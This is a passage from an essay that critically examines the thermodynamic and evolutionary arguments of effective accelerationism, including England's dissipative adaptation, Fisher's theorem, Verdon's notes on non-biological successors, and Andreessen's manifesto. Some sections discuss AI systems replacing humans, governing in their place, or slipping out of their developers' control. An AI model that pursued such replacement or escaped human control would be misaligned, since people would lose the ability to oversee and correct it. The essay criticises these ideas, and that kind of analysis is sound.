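Q is the heat the system releases into its surroundings along the path, T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. P(path) is the probability that the system follows the path from its starting point. P(reverse path) is the probability that it follows the path backwards if it starts from the end with every velocity reversed and any outside force also runs in reverse.

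The odds of a process over its reverse grow exponentially with the heat it releases. A molecular change that releases 3 kT is about 20 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely. A billiard ball that loses one joule to the cloth at room temperature releases about 2.5 × 10^20 kT, so nobody will ever see the reverse happen.

But the relation only compares a path with its own reverse. Going from A to B may be far more likely than going back from B to A, while going from A to some other state C is even more likely. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, repeats an anonymous referee's warning that a path that absorbs work has an advantage over its own reverse, but not necessarily over completely different routes from the same starting point.

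### Four terms

To compare B with C, Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took a version of the Crooks relation for each journey and divided one by the other. In their formula, B and C are states that an observer can recognise, such as "there are a thousand bacteria in this dish", and an enormous number of atomic arrangements fit each description. In simplified notation, the formula is:

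ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = −ΔD + ΔR + ΔW − ΔF

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of reaching B rather than C in a given time. Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C.

D is the distance from thermal equilibrium, the condition matter settles into when nothing drives it. The minus sign favors the state closer to equilibrium, which is why coffee cools and dead wood rots.

R, the logarithm of the probability of reversal, has a plus sign, so a state that is easier to go back from is also easier to reach. Chemical reactions have to cross energy barriers, and lowering a barrier speeds up the reaction in both directions, much as a low pass between two mountain valleys makes the journey easier both ways.

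W is the average work, in units of kT, that the system absorbs and dissipates on the way. Dissipative adaptation gets its name from this term.

F corrects for the spread of the dissipated work around its average. It is subtracted, which favours routes whose dissipation varies less. If the work follows a bell curve, F is half the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the route to B dissipates 5 kT more on average than the route to C, with a standard deviation of 3 kT, and the route to C doesn't vary at all. F is then 4.5 for B and zero for C, which cancels nearly all of B's advantage.

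Suppose B dissipates 5 kT more than C and everything else is equal. The odds in favour of B are then e^5, or about 148 to 1. But if the reverse of the path to B is also less likely than the reverse of the path to C, by a factor of e^10, then ΔR is −10. The terms add up to −5, and the odds are about 148 to 1 against B, even though it dissipates more.

Everything else is rarely equal, because by the Crooks relation a path that releases more heat also tends to be harder to reverse. B can dissipate 5 kT more than C and still be equally likely if its reversal is less likely than C's by a factor of e^5, because the two terms then cancel. The formula is still correct, but nobody can predict an outcome from W alone. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in the preprint of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, acknowledge that finding the reversal probabilities would require complete knowledge of how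 fast every possible change happens, so that "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation".

They still argue for a general tendency. A large collection of particles has a vast number of possible states. Even among states that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, some will have formed through much more reliable dissipation of energy than others, and an observer should expect to find those.

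Perunov and his colleagues' simplest illustration is a particle in the middle of three hollows, with a hill of equal height on either side. With no outside force, the particle is as likely to hop left as right. A force then moves the left hollow and the left hill up and down together, so the climb back out of the left hollow stays the same. The climb from the middle changes, and the particle mostly crosses the left hill when it is low, drops into a hollow that is also low, and releases heat. If the hills are 10 kT high and the force moves the left one up and down by 5 kT, the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left hill is lowest, and each hop left at that point releases 5 kT. Over a whole cycle, the odds average about 27 to 1. The more likely direction is also the one that releases more heat, but only because Perunov and his colleagues set up the model so that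 the climb back to the middle was equally hard from either side.

### Conditions and cautions

The formula applies to a system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that they absorb heat without getting warmer. An outside drive must also do work on the system. A regularly shaken dish of bacteria in a warm water bath meets both conditions.

Experiments give this physics some support. Perunov and colleagues cite silver nanorods that assembled under light of different colours and came to resonate with the colour shone on them. Ganascini, Lopes da Silva and Valente (2025), in *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system*, write that experiments on self-organising biomolecules have confirmed a relation of this type.

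In his own papers, England cautions that much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return it to where it started. He also warned, in his 2015 article on dissipative adaptation, that a system that absorbed a lot of work in the past may not be able to do so now. A singer who hits the right note can make a goblet absorb energy until it shatters, but the shards barely respond to the note. Marsh describes a toy chemistry simulation by England and two colleagues in which the system absorbed extra work along the way and ended up in states that were worse at absorbing it.

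England's hypothesis is about the history of a structure and does not imply that energy use keeps growing, whereas the e/acc notes expect civilisations to capture energy "at grander and grander scale".

### Whether more dissipation is better

Models of biological machinery can become less efficient as they dissipate more energy, which counts against the idea that dissipation is what makes life work well. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives examples, including a model of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells and runs on the fuel molecule ATP. The model used reaction rates fitted to experimental data and included a load that pulled the motor backwards. As the concentration of ATP was raised from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation increased, but efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that went into pulling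 the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell.

Another model was a chemical oscillator representing a circadian clock, the internal timer that keeps an organism on a daily rhythm. Baiesi and Maes varied how readily one pair of opposite reactions took place. The clock kept the most regular time at an intermediate setting, and its periods were less even at settings with more dissipation. They explain that dissipation measures only how far a process differs from its own reverse, while performance also depends on how often each change happens in either direction. Two processes can dissipate equally even if these changes happen more often in one than in the other.

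These results come from models and concern how well a biological machine works once it exists. The four-term formula concerns how likely a state is to form, so the two don't contradict each other. But anyone who treats energy use as a measure of how well life is doing has to explain why a molecular motor wastes a larger share of its fuel when fuel is plentiful.

Some physicists have proposed a stronger principle than England's, that systems far from equilibrium settle into whatever state produces entropy fastest. (Entropy production is, roughly, the heat released divided by the temperature.) The evidence for it is thin. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea but calls it hypothetical and says the experimental work needed to validate it is insufficiently developed. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the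 logic of biological evolution* offers a counterexample from metabolism, in which cells turning glucose into their own components produce only slightly more entropy than the second law of thermodynamics requires.

Mandal, Sen and Astumian (2022), in *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems*, modelled an enzyme in a narrow channel, with the substance it consumes concentrated at one end and the product at the other. The enzyme dissipates energy wherever it converts one into the other, and it may drift towards one end, depending on whether it moves faster empty or loaded and how quickly it lets go of each substance. If it moves equally fast empty and loaded, it doesn't drift, though it still dissipates energy. Mandal and colleagues conclude that systems evolve towards the greatest kinetic stability, not the greatest dissipation. That is a broad conclusion to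 draw from one mechanism, but the example shows that a system can dissipate energy without the dissipation determining its direction.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on dissipative adaptation is theoretical. Ganascini and colleagues modeled a quantum system that a single photon can push from one stable state into another. In most conditions, the chance of this change rose and fell with the work the system absorbed, as the hypothesis predicts. But this relation failed when they coupled the system's two sites at intermediate strength and used a photon of almost exactly one frequency. The system then changed state almost every time across a range of photon frequencies, including some at which it absorbed less than the maximum work. With stronger coupling or a shorter pulse, the usual relation returned.

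In *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026) studied a quantum particle that can tunnel between two wells. They derived an equation that links its jumps to the work it absorbs, which extends England's idea to a new kind of system. But they found that strong driving might hold the particle in the less favourable well without a clear increase in the energy it absorbs. They consider the argument over kinetics and dissipation unsettled.

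Two other studies are about order more generally. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) simulated tiny particles that take in energy and assemble into patterns. Without any selection for dissipation, the particles formed both stripes and clusters of three. When the simulation kept only histories with low dissipation, they still formed an ordered pattern, the clusters of three.

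Riedl, Wattiez and colleagues (2026), in *Collective order reorganizes dissipation and powers an active engine*, measured something similar with real objects. They put motorised spheres in a round arena, where they rolled about chaotically at first and then sometimes began to rotate together. In this ordered state, the spheres moved faster and drew less power. The result shows that the more orderly of two driven states can dissipate less. However, the experiment was not meant to test England's hypothesis, and it compares the two states once they exist, not how they formed.

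On the other side, *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) argues for a bias towards histories with more total dissipation, and tries to show mathematically when this bias would produce molecules that copy themselves and evolve. It explicitly does not assume that nature maximises entropy production. *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane*, a review, suggests that a capacity for dissipation could have helped complex reaction networks form before life existed. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper reports an observation of life emerging because it dissipates energy.

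### A tree, two planets and the universe

The LessWrong essay accepts England's derivation and examines what it can predict. Its example is a tree and its soil, enclosed by a barrier that lets through only light and heat. Sunlight is the drive, and the surroundings are the heat bath. The tree turns some of the light into sugar, burns the sugar, and gives off heat. Without the tree, the same light would heat the soil directly. Total dissipation is about the same either way, so W gives the tree hardly any advantage, while a heap of rotted wood is closer to equilibrium. The essay concludes that the treeless state should prevail in the long run.

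This comparison is rough, because leaves and bare soil absorb different fractions of the light and so need not dissipate the same amount of energy. The essay also guesses that a seed's death would be easier to reverse than its growth into a tree, and treats this as making the tree less likely, yet a healthy seed in good soil usually does sprout. These objections don't make the formula useful for prediction, since they show that predicting what will happen to the seed requires studying seeds.

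The essay then compares Earth with Mercury. Mercury is much smaller but gets 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does. Yet it has no life, which counts against the idea that a large flow of energy is enough to produce life. The formula compares two possible futures of one system, so comparing two planets does not test it. It would be fairer to compare Earth with life and Earth without it. The essay argues that the two also hardly differ in dissipation, because sunlight ends up as heat that the planet radiates into space whether or not it passes through a food chain first.

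The formula applies to parts of the universe that receive energy from outside, such as Earth, but not to the universe as a whole, which has no outside source of energy as far as anyone knows. A result about externally driven systems therefore can't establish the "will of the universe" that the e/acc notes refer to. Appealing to entropy in general wouldn't help either. Black holes account for far more of the universe's entropy than all its stars and planets, and dropping a planet into a black hole would produce more entropy than populating it.

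### Fisher's theorem

The e/acc notes also invoke a result from biology, the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means the expected number of surviving offspring. The genetic variance measures how much individuals differ in fitness, counting only differences that parents reliably pass on to their offspring.

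Suppose that half the bacteria in a flask leave 1 descendant each per generation and the other half leave 1.2. Average fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. A generation later, the faster type makes up about 54.5% of the population, and average fitness has risen to about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 is the variance divided by the original average, which is the form the theorem takes when generations are separate. Once only the faster type is left, the variance is zero, and selection cannot raise average fitness again until a mutation creates a new difference in fitness.

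The theorem covers only the part of the change that comes from selection, with the environment held fixed. Harmful mutations, bad luck or a changing climate can easily undo the gain, and so can the population's own success. Taller trees get more light than their neighbours, so selection favours height. But once every tree is tall, none gets more light than before, and all must maintain a tall trunk. Later theorists extended the mathematics to include mutation, chance and changing conditions, and found that adaptation can decline on average, notably while a population is shrinking.

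Fitness is also different from intelligence or complexity. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, and they do very well without one. Applying the theorem to companies or AI systems would first require defining what counts as an offspring and how faithfully it inherits its parent's traits. Even then, the theorem would show only that selection favours whatever leaves more offspring under present conditions.

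### What this implies about life, intelligence and AI

The physics supports some claims about life. Organisms need a flow of energy to stay alive. Perunov and colleagues note that each act of self-copying must, on average, release some minimum amount of heat, because copying is so much more likely than its reverse. It is reasonable to suspect that flows of energy helped the first self-copying molecules to form.

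It is less clear how much England's picture explains. *Origins of Life* (2017) points out that the underlying equation applies to any irreversible change and contains nothing specific to life or replication. It argues that dissipation results from the selection of information rather than driving it. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls the picture very elegant but considers it an open question whether real living things behave that way.

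None of the four terms in England's formula measures intelligence. A data centre and a warehouse full of electric heaters give off the same heat if each draws 100 megawatts, whatever the data centre is computing. Verdon's company is trying to build computers that use much less energy, which is sensible but seems inconsistent with his view that dissipation is a measure of progress.

A defender of e/acc could correctly answer that intelligence finds new sources of energy. Uranium that would have stayed in the ground now heats water in reactors because people understood what it was, and a more intelligent civilisation might do the same on a larger scale. But this is a claim about what intelligent beings would do once they existed. Nobody can use the formula to calculate the odds that they will arise or last without working out how hard each step would be to reverse, which is impossible to do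 for a planet. The same problem arises with markets. The formula may apply in principle to the world economy, since it is matter under sunlight, but nobody could calculate whether an economy with free markets is a more probable arrangement of that matter than one with central planning.

The formula would not settle the moral question of whether people should go along with a thermodynamic bias, even if such a bias existed. The physics also gives no reason to expect AI to govern rather than humans, because a world governed by either could draw the same power from the same sun and would then dissipate energy at the same rate.

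## From a law of physics to a duty to build successors

Verdon and "bayeslord" published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. They describe the text as "quickly put together", and its bullet points run from the origin of life to the regulation of technology without separating premises from conclusions. A reader can still piece together an argument for building non-human successors:

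1. The universe favours matter that captures free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this process.
3. Higher forms of intelligence will be better at finding energy, so the process will favour them, and to spread to the stars they will have to run on something other than biology.
4. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
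5. Nobody owes any loyalty to the biological substrate.
6. So people should work on technology that moves consciousness and intelligence to non-biological substrates.

Verdon and bayeslord don't write that humans should disappear, and their word for the move, "transduced", could cover uploading human minds as well as building new ones. But no step in their argument requires humans to remain, and the argument would be the same if every future mind were a machine people had built from scratch. It therefore makes experiential succession at least acceptable, and desirable if biological humans turn out to slow the process down.

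England's physics does not support the first premise. Even if it did, the later steps would need support of their own.

### From entropy to utility

In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon explained why life counts as a case of the process. People, he said, are "far more efficient at producing heat" than a rock of similar mass. But a person gives off only about 100 watts, while the same mass of burning wood can give off tens of thousands. Verdon would answer that a bonfire goes out, whereas living things look for more fuel. That is true, but then life is distinguished by its ability to keep going, and the rate at which it makes heat hardly matters.

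The step to capitalism depends on competition. Verdon and bayeslord describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and claim in the notes that resources typically go to those that are useful to civilisation. This is often true, since a bakery whose bread nobody likes will close. But suppose two fleets fish the same lake. The fleet that catches more fish earns more money and can buy more boats, and in a few years the lake is empty. The fleet that was better at capturing energy won the competition, but the people who relied on the lake have less to eat.

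A bigger problem is that Verdon and bayeslord change their wording. Near the start of the notes, the favoured futures are those in which matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". When they later discuss the "will of the universe", civilisations convert it "to utility". They give no reason for the change and never define utility. Producing entropy doesn't always produce anything useful. When oil companies burn off unwanted gas at the well, the flame turns free energy into entropy about as thoroughly as a hospital boiler burning the same gas, but only the boiler benefits anyone.

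"Utility" may mean only usefulness for preserving and copying a form of matter, as it seems to in the first bullet point. The process might well favour utility in that sense, but it need not make anyone better off. The spread of mould through a damp house favours the same kind of utility. In economics, utility usually measures how far people get what they prefer. More of that would be welcome, but no result in thermodynamics is about preferences. The argument's forecast depends on the physical sense of the word, but the forecast is attractive only in the economic sense.

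### What is favoured and what is good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality start with statements about what is and then slip into statements about what ought to be. He asked only that they explain the change. In the notes, the phrase "will of the universe" stands in for that explanation. A will sounds like something a person could obey, but the laws of thermodynamics describe what matter does, and they don't oblige anyone to want it.

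A reader's comment below the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor spends the rest of the appointment explaining how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem, and the explanation could be entirely correct.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", tried to base ethics on evolution. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes an 1851 passage in which Spencer attacked proposals to protect the poor, arguing that by "the natural order of things" society is "constantly excreting" its weaker members. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Spencer treated "more evolved" as if it meant "better", although "fittest" means only fittest to survive. Moore argued that people can sensibly ask whether things with any given natural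 property are good. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved things are good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

Moore's argument does not rule out that goodness is a natural property. People could sensibly ask whether water was H2O until chemists discovered it was. But the chemists had evidence, and anyone who identifies the good with a physical quantity needs evidence too. Verdon and bayeslord write that consuming free energy faster is "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking. That is true if the aim is to produce entropy, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have that aim.

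The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, went further in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He pointed out that conditions determine which organisms are fittest. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that societies make moral progress by fighting the process that produced them. He later compared civilisation to a garden, where people keep alive plants that would otherwise lose to weeds.

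Gardeners are part of nature too, which is a difficulty for Huxley but a much worse one for anyone who wants to follow the will of the universe. If that will is whatever happens under the laws of physics, then a government follows it as faithfully by banning advanced AI as a company does by building it. Verdon and bayeslord presumably mean the general tendency, not every event. But extinction is about as general as any tendency in biology, since most species that ever lived are extinct, and nobody thinks this is a reason to exterminate the rest.

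Vidal defends drawing values from nature. He thinks everyone does it and that what matters is doing it well. He contrasts Spencer's reasoning with an inference that few people would challenge, from "humans need biodiversity" to "we should promote biodiversity". But both inferences combine facts about nature with a value that comes from somewhere else. The inference about biodiversity works because almost everyone already thinks it bad for people to go without what they need. Spencer's reasoning requires the belief that a society is better off when its weakest members die, which most people reject.

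### Opposite advice from the same physics

Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, also based an ethics on thermodynamics. Vidal gives his rule of 1912 in English: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Free energy cannot be recovered once it has dissipated, and Ostwald thought that all culture consists in limiting this loss so that more of the energy serves human purposes. He derived fairness from the same rule, because unfair treatment provokes resistance, and the resulting struggle uses up energy that could have been put to good use. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he thought civilisation progressed through better coordination, which meant less waste.

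Ostwald would have put out the flame at the oil well, but someone who took the opening of the e/acc notes literally would have no reason to, because the flame produces entropy quickly and effectively. Robert Freitas, whose 1979 rule Vidal also quotes, asked all living beings to act "so as to minimize the total entropy of the universe". The second law of thermodynamics rules out reducing the total, so they could at most slow its increase. Even that would be the opposite of what the universe favours, according to the notes.

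Ostwald's rule allows growth. Vidal uses it to argue for capturing the light of the Sun and other stars, and cites an estimate that the Sun sends 81 million gigawatts per person into space, about four trillion times what a person in an industrial country used in the 1980s. His advice is close to Verdon's goal of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. They agree because they want similar things for life, not because of the second law, which is equally true whether people want to burn fuel, save it or leave it in the ground.

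### Helping what is bound to happen

Verdon and bayeslord write in the notes that higher intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored", but they also ask readers to speed its arrival and criticise people who would slow it down. If its arrival depends on people's help, then it isn't certain, and people can still decide against it.

They could reply that the outcome is only likely, or that it is certain but could come sooner. Either reply is consistent, but hastening an outcome is worthwhile only if the outcome is good, and even then not always. Parents expecting a baby in June look forward to the birth but would be alarmed if it came in February.

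Verdon still makes both claims. The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him in 2026 for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, where Verdon called progress "inevitable" and said people don't have the power to stop it. When Hsu asked for a scenario in which the people who fear AI get their way, Verdon described a world government that takes over the top laboratories and rules through a single AI. He said he would rather die than let that happen. His fear is reasonable only if people can stop progress, or at least divert it for a long time.

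The slogan "Accelerate or die", which he repeated to Manifold, suggests that whoever holds back will lose to whoever does not, which is another reason to help. This repeats Land's argument from competition. It gives each country or company a motive to hurry, but if they all hurry, they could end up with a result that none of them wanted.

### Substrates and forks

A sensible idea lies behind having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If a silicon mind could suffer, its suffering would matter, and its lack of neurons would be no excuse for causing it. But including more beings in our moral concern gives us no reason to exclude those who already count.

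Verdon and bayeslord have a practical reason for leaving biology behind. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and they think intelligence will have to change its substrate to get there. The journey would certainly be easier for machines, which is a good reason to send them, but people could do so while biological humans stayed in charge at home.

The notes also contain an argument from evolution, that human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself". Taken literally, the comparison supports coexistence, because a biological fork splits one population into two and neither has to disappear. Polar bears split off from brown bears, for example, and brown bears still exist.

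The Neanderthals are a less comfortable precedent. They died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. A Neanderthal who foresaw this would have had good reason to object, even though people today may be glad to exist. And because Neanderthals had no way to prevent their extinction, it doesn't show what a species with a choice should do.

The argument would also give people a reason to start wars. Almost everyone alive has ancestors who met because of some war or famine, and would not exist without it. They can be glad to be alive without having any reason to start a war to bring future people into existence.

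### "Zombie" intelligences

Verdon and bayeslord tell readers of the notes not to worry about creating "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. This cannot be right if "zombie" has its philosophical meaning, an imaginary being that has no experiences but behaves exactly like one that does. Selection acts on what things do, so neither a zombie nor its conscious twin could outcompete the other.

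They probably use "zombie" more loosely, to mean an AI that is highly intelligent but has no experiences. They would then be claiming that consciousness helps an AI think better or use less energy. Their only support is an earlier bullet point, where they posit that consciousness is "a natural limit of intelligence" and arrives by "a simple phase transition" once a system is large and refined enough. But if that were true, highly intelligent zombies could not exist, so none could be at a disadvantage. They give no other reason to think that consciousness helps.

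Some facts about human beings support their view. Damage to the brain's visual cortex can cause blindsight, in which people can often point to objects that they insist they can't see. They do this far less well than people with normal sight, so in human brains awareness may go with better performance. But chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they do it by having experiences. Evolution may have produced human intelligence in a way that involves consciousness without this being the only way or the most efficient one, just as flapping wings work for birds but would be a disadvantage for an airliner.

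Verdon and bayeslord want to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, as if the two were the same thing. If intelligence can exist without consciousness, a process that selects for intelligence might fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing. Competition among the machines would never reveal this, because they would all be working perfectly well. Verdon now seems to regard the matter as less settled. He told Manifold that whether machines are conscious is about to become "a serious debate", which it was not a couple of years earlier.

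### If the physics is only a myth

Defenders of e/acc could give up the derivation from physics and keep the advice, and some of Verdon's remarks would help them do so. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called e/acc "a sort of meta-heuristic", a thin framework from which people can develop more definite views. He also said the movement enjoys leaving people unsure whether it is serious, and gave its talk of thermodynamics as a god as an example. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one of his posts in this style, which says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". On this reading, the physics is a story that encourages people to build things, and the value is separate from it. Verdon told Fridman the core thesis is that the process of adaptation that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going".

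This answers Hume's objection, because the premises now include a value. Moore noticed that Spencer had a similar answer available. In places Spencer judged life by whether it brought more pleasure than pain, which would make evolution at most a sign of where to find pleasure.

"Keep trying many different things" is often good advice. It works best when failures are small, as when a bad restaurant closes and the town still has the others. It is much less reliable for an experiment that involves everyone at once and that nobody can repeat if it goes wrong.

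But once defenders state a value openly, they have to justify it, and growth is a poor ultimate value. People want a company or a vegetable patch to grow for the sake of something else, and they want children to grow only up to a point.

Consciousness is a much better candidate. It may be extremely rare, and all known conscious life is on or near one planet, where an asteroid could end it. Spreading it to other planets, and to sturdier bodies if these can be conscious, is a reasonable ambition that can be justified without thermodynamics.

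Someone with this ambition would still want to know whether the machines were conscious before relying on them to carry on, and would compare the danger of hurrying with the danger of waiting. Suppose that other disasters have a one in a thousand chance per century of ending civilisation. Waiting ten years would then add about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, and would be worth it if the extra research reduced the danger from AI by more than that. Waiting a thousand years would add about 1 percentage point, which is much harder to justify. With other numbers, the same comparison might favour hurrying.

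### What Verdon has said since 2022

Verdon's forecasts have become more hopeful for humans. In December 2023, Fridman asked him whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, that there would also be AI "not anchored to anything biological", and that "both will coexist". Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would favour AI over humans. Verdon replied that companies keep running the AI systems that people find useful, and he compared this market to the breeding of dogs from wolves. He added that he was not sure AI alone would outcompete humans and AI together.

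In chess, teams of humans and computers could still beat the strongest programs in 2005, but the programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing. The comparison with dogs also assumes that humans go on doing the selecting, which would no longer hold if AI systems became one another's main customers. On the same Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon predicted that everything will converge on whatever arrangement leads to "maximal growth". His forecast of coexistence therefore depends on humans continuing to contribute to growth, and he did not promise to defend them if they stopped contributing.

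By 2026 he was describing a symbiosis in which AI helps people improve their own genes. He told Manifold that e/acc's goals do not mean "we have to leave our brains behind". He would "absolutely" upload himself. Many transhumanists share that hope, though the notes distance e/acc from them. In his view, humans who stay as they are would gradually lose fitness and die out, others would change their genes or merge with machines, and some minds would be purely synthetic. He expects all of this to happen and is "at peace" with it.

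These statements soften the 2022 position but don't replace it. The notes never ruled out coexistence, and someone at peace with every outcome is also at peace with those in which biological humans are gone. In 2022 Verdon and bayeslord denied any special allegiance to biology. Verdon now goes further in one respect, asking how to "align humans and our culture" with the persistence of machines, so that people would adapt to what machines need as well as machines adapting to what people need.

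He also still derives the good from physics, but he is less consistent about which physical quantity it is. In the interview with Hsu, he named free-energy capture, persistence and intelligence at different points. He argued that they go together because whatever maximises its persistence also takes in as much free energy as it can. Bacterial spores are a counterexample, since they can survive for centuries by using almost none.

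Towards the end, Verdon settled on intelligence as "the ultimate good". He would measure a civilisation's intelligence by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This is a clear improvement on entropy, and it fits his work on efficient computers. But it no longer follows from thermodynamics, which gives no reason to prefer a watt that runs a computer to one that runs a heater.

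The formula also leaves out how anyone feels. Verdon told Manifold that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, and that pleasure and pain are only a biased and noisy estimate of a creature's chances of persisting. Pain may well have evolved to provide such an estimate, but a migraine hardly ever kills anyone, so on this account it would be only a false alarm. Verdon does not seem to believe this himself, because in the same interview he urged people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

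## What the techno-optimist manifestos say about humans and machines

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) tells readers to study Verdon and "bayeslord", but he does not share their indifference to what minds are made of. He puts people at the center and describes machines as serving them. Most of the text consists of short declarations that begin "We believe", and he often gives no support for them.

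### Machines as servants

Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us" and that "All the machines work for us." In his view, people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". He expects abundance to let the population grow to 50 billion or more, and much further once people settle other planets. He borrows the economist Julian Simon's idea that people are "the ultimate resource", because more people have more new ideas, and he lists depopulation as an enemy. He also opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals. He would presumably also object to an AI keeping people that way.

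None of this is compatible with experiential succession, which leaves no people. Andreessen is less firm about control. Late in the manifesto, he addresses the complaint that technology takes choices away from people as machines make decisions for them. He calls this "undoubtedly true" but replies that people gain more freedom from material abundance than they lose. This is a good answer when a machine is choosing the route to the airport but a poor one when it is choosing the laws, because people would then keep their new freedom only as long as the machine allowed it. Andreessen doesn't say at what point people should stop trading choice for abundance.

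### Why the machines would go on working for people

Andreessen's reasons for expecting machines to benefit everyone come mostly from economics. The main one is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described two centuries ago. A chef who peels potatoes faster than the kitchen porter still leaves the peeling to him, because it would take time away from her cooking. Andreessen concludes that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". He adds that technology raises wages because wages follow productivity.

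But the porter has a job because the chef's time is scarce. If the restaurant could cheaply make more chefs, it would have one of them do the peeling. And if a robot can do an hour's peeling for 50 cents, nobody will pay a person much more than 50 cents an hour to do it. Andreessen imagines entrepreneurs "deploying unlimited numbers of people and machines". If the supply of machines were unlimited, their time would not be scarce, and comparative advantage would no longer protect anyone's wages. Falling prices would help, since 50 cents might buy a lot if robots made nearly everything. But people would still need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of the robots for them.

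Andreessen can point to three hundred years in which machines spread and wages rose. That is strong evidence about machines that took over some tasks and left others to people, but weaker evidence about AI that can do every task. His claim that falling prices benefit everyone also assumes that everyone still has money to spend.

### Land's spiral and the patron saints

Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Land. He keeps Land's feedback loop but presents humans as its beneficiaries, whereas Land considered humanity only its temporary host. In the manifesto the machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward", which sounds as unstoppable as anything in Land's "Meltdown". But Andreessen is not a consistent determinist. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", wants people to keep the spiral going,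 and near the end quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined".

The manifesto closes with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work Andreessen recommends in place of endnotes. The list is alphabetical by first name, so the founders of e/acc, whose online handles begin with an @ sign, come first and second, and Land is 43rd. One entry, John Galt, is a character in a novel. The list includes people with conflicting views, such as Ludwig von Mises, who opposed almost all state intervention in the economy, and Brad DeLong, who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury.

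Another is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who launched Futurism with a manifesto in 1909. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that he later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen adapts a passage from the 1909 text without naming Marinetti there. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent attack on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, which must force them "to bow before man".

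Read literally, the passage is about human supremacy, the opposite of succession. But it seems to base that supremacy on strength. A few lines later Andreessen writes, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." If people are entitled to rule because they are the strongest, a stronger machine would have a better claim. Andreessen doesn't draw this conclusion, and he also values people for other things, such as their creativity. But a machine might be more creative than people too. The view that people have a right to govern themselves, however weak or dull they are, avoids this difficulty.

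Andreessen also borrows from Nietzsche, with a section called "Becoming Technological Supermen" and a long quotation about the "Last Man", who wants only comfort. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, that speech comes soon after the announcement that man is something to be overcome, a line Land adapted in "Meltdown". Andreessen leaves that line out and asks his supermen for technical education, practical skills and teamwork.

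### Delay as a form of murder

Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes and pandemics. His concern here is for human beings, and the claim is partly true, since if AI finds a cure five years sooner, it will save some people who would otherwise have died.

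Andreessen, however, counts only the deaths that delay would cause. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. In countries that had approved it, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. Kelsey could not have known in advance that she was right, and if the drug had been safe, her caution would have kept a useful treatment from patients. A sensible rule has to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of going ahead too soon. Andreessen objects to "any" delay, which leaves no room for that comparison, even for an AI that its developers are no longer sure they can control.

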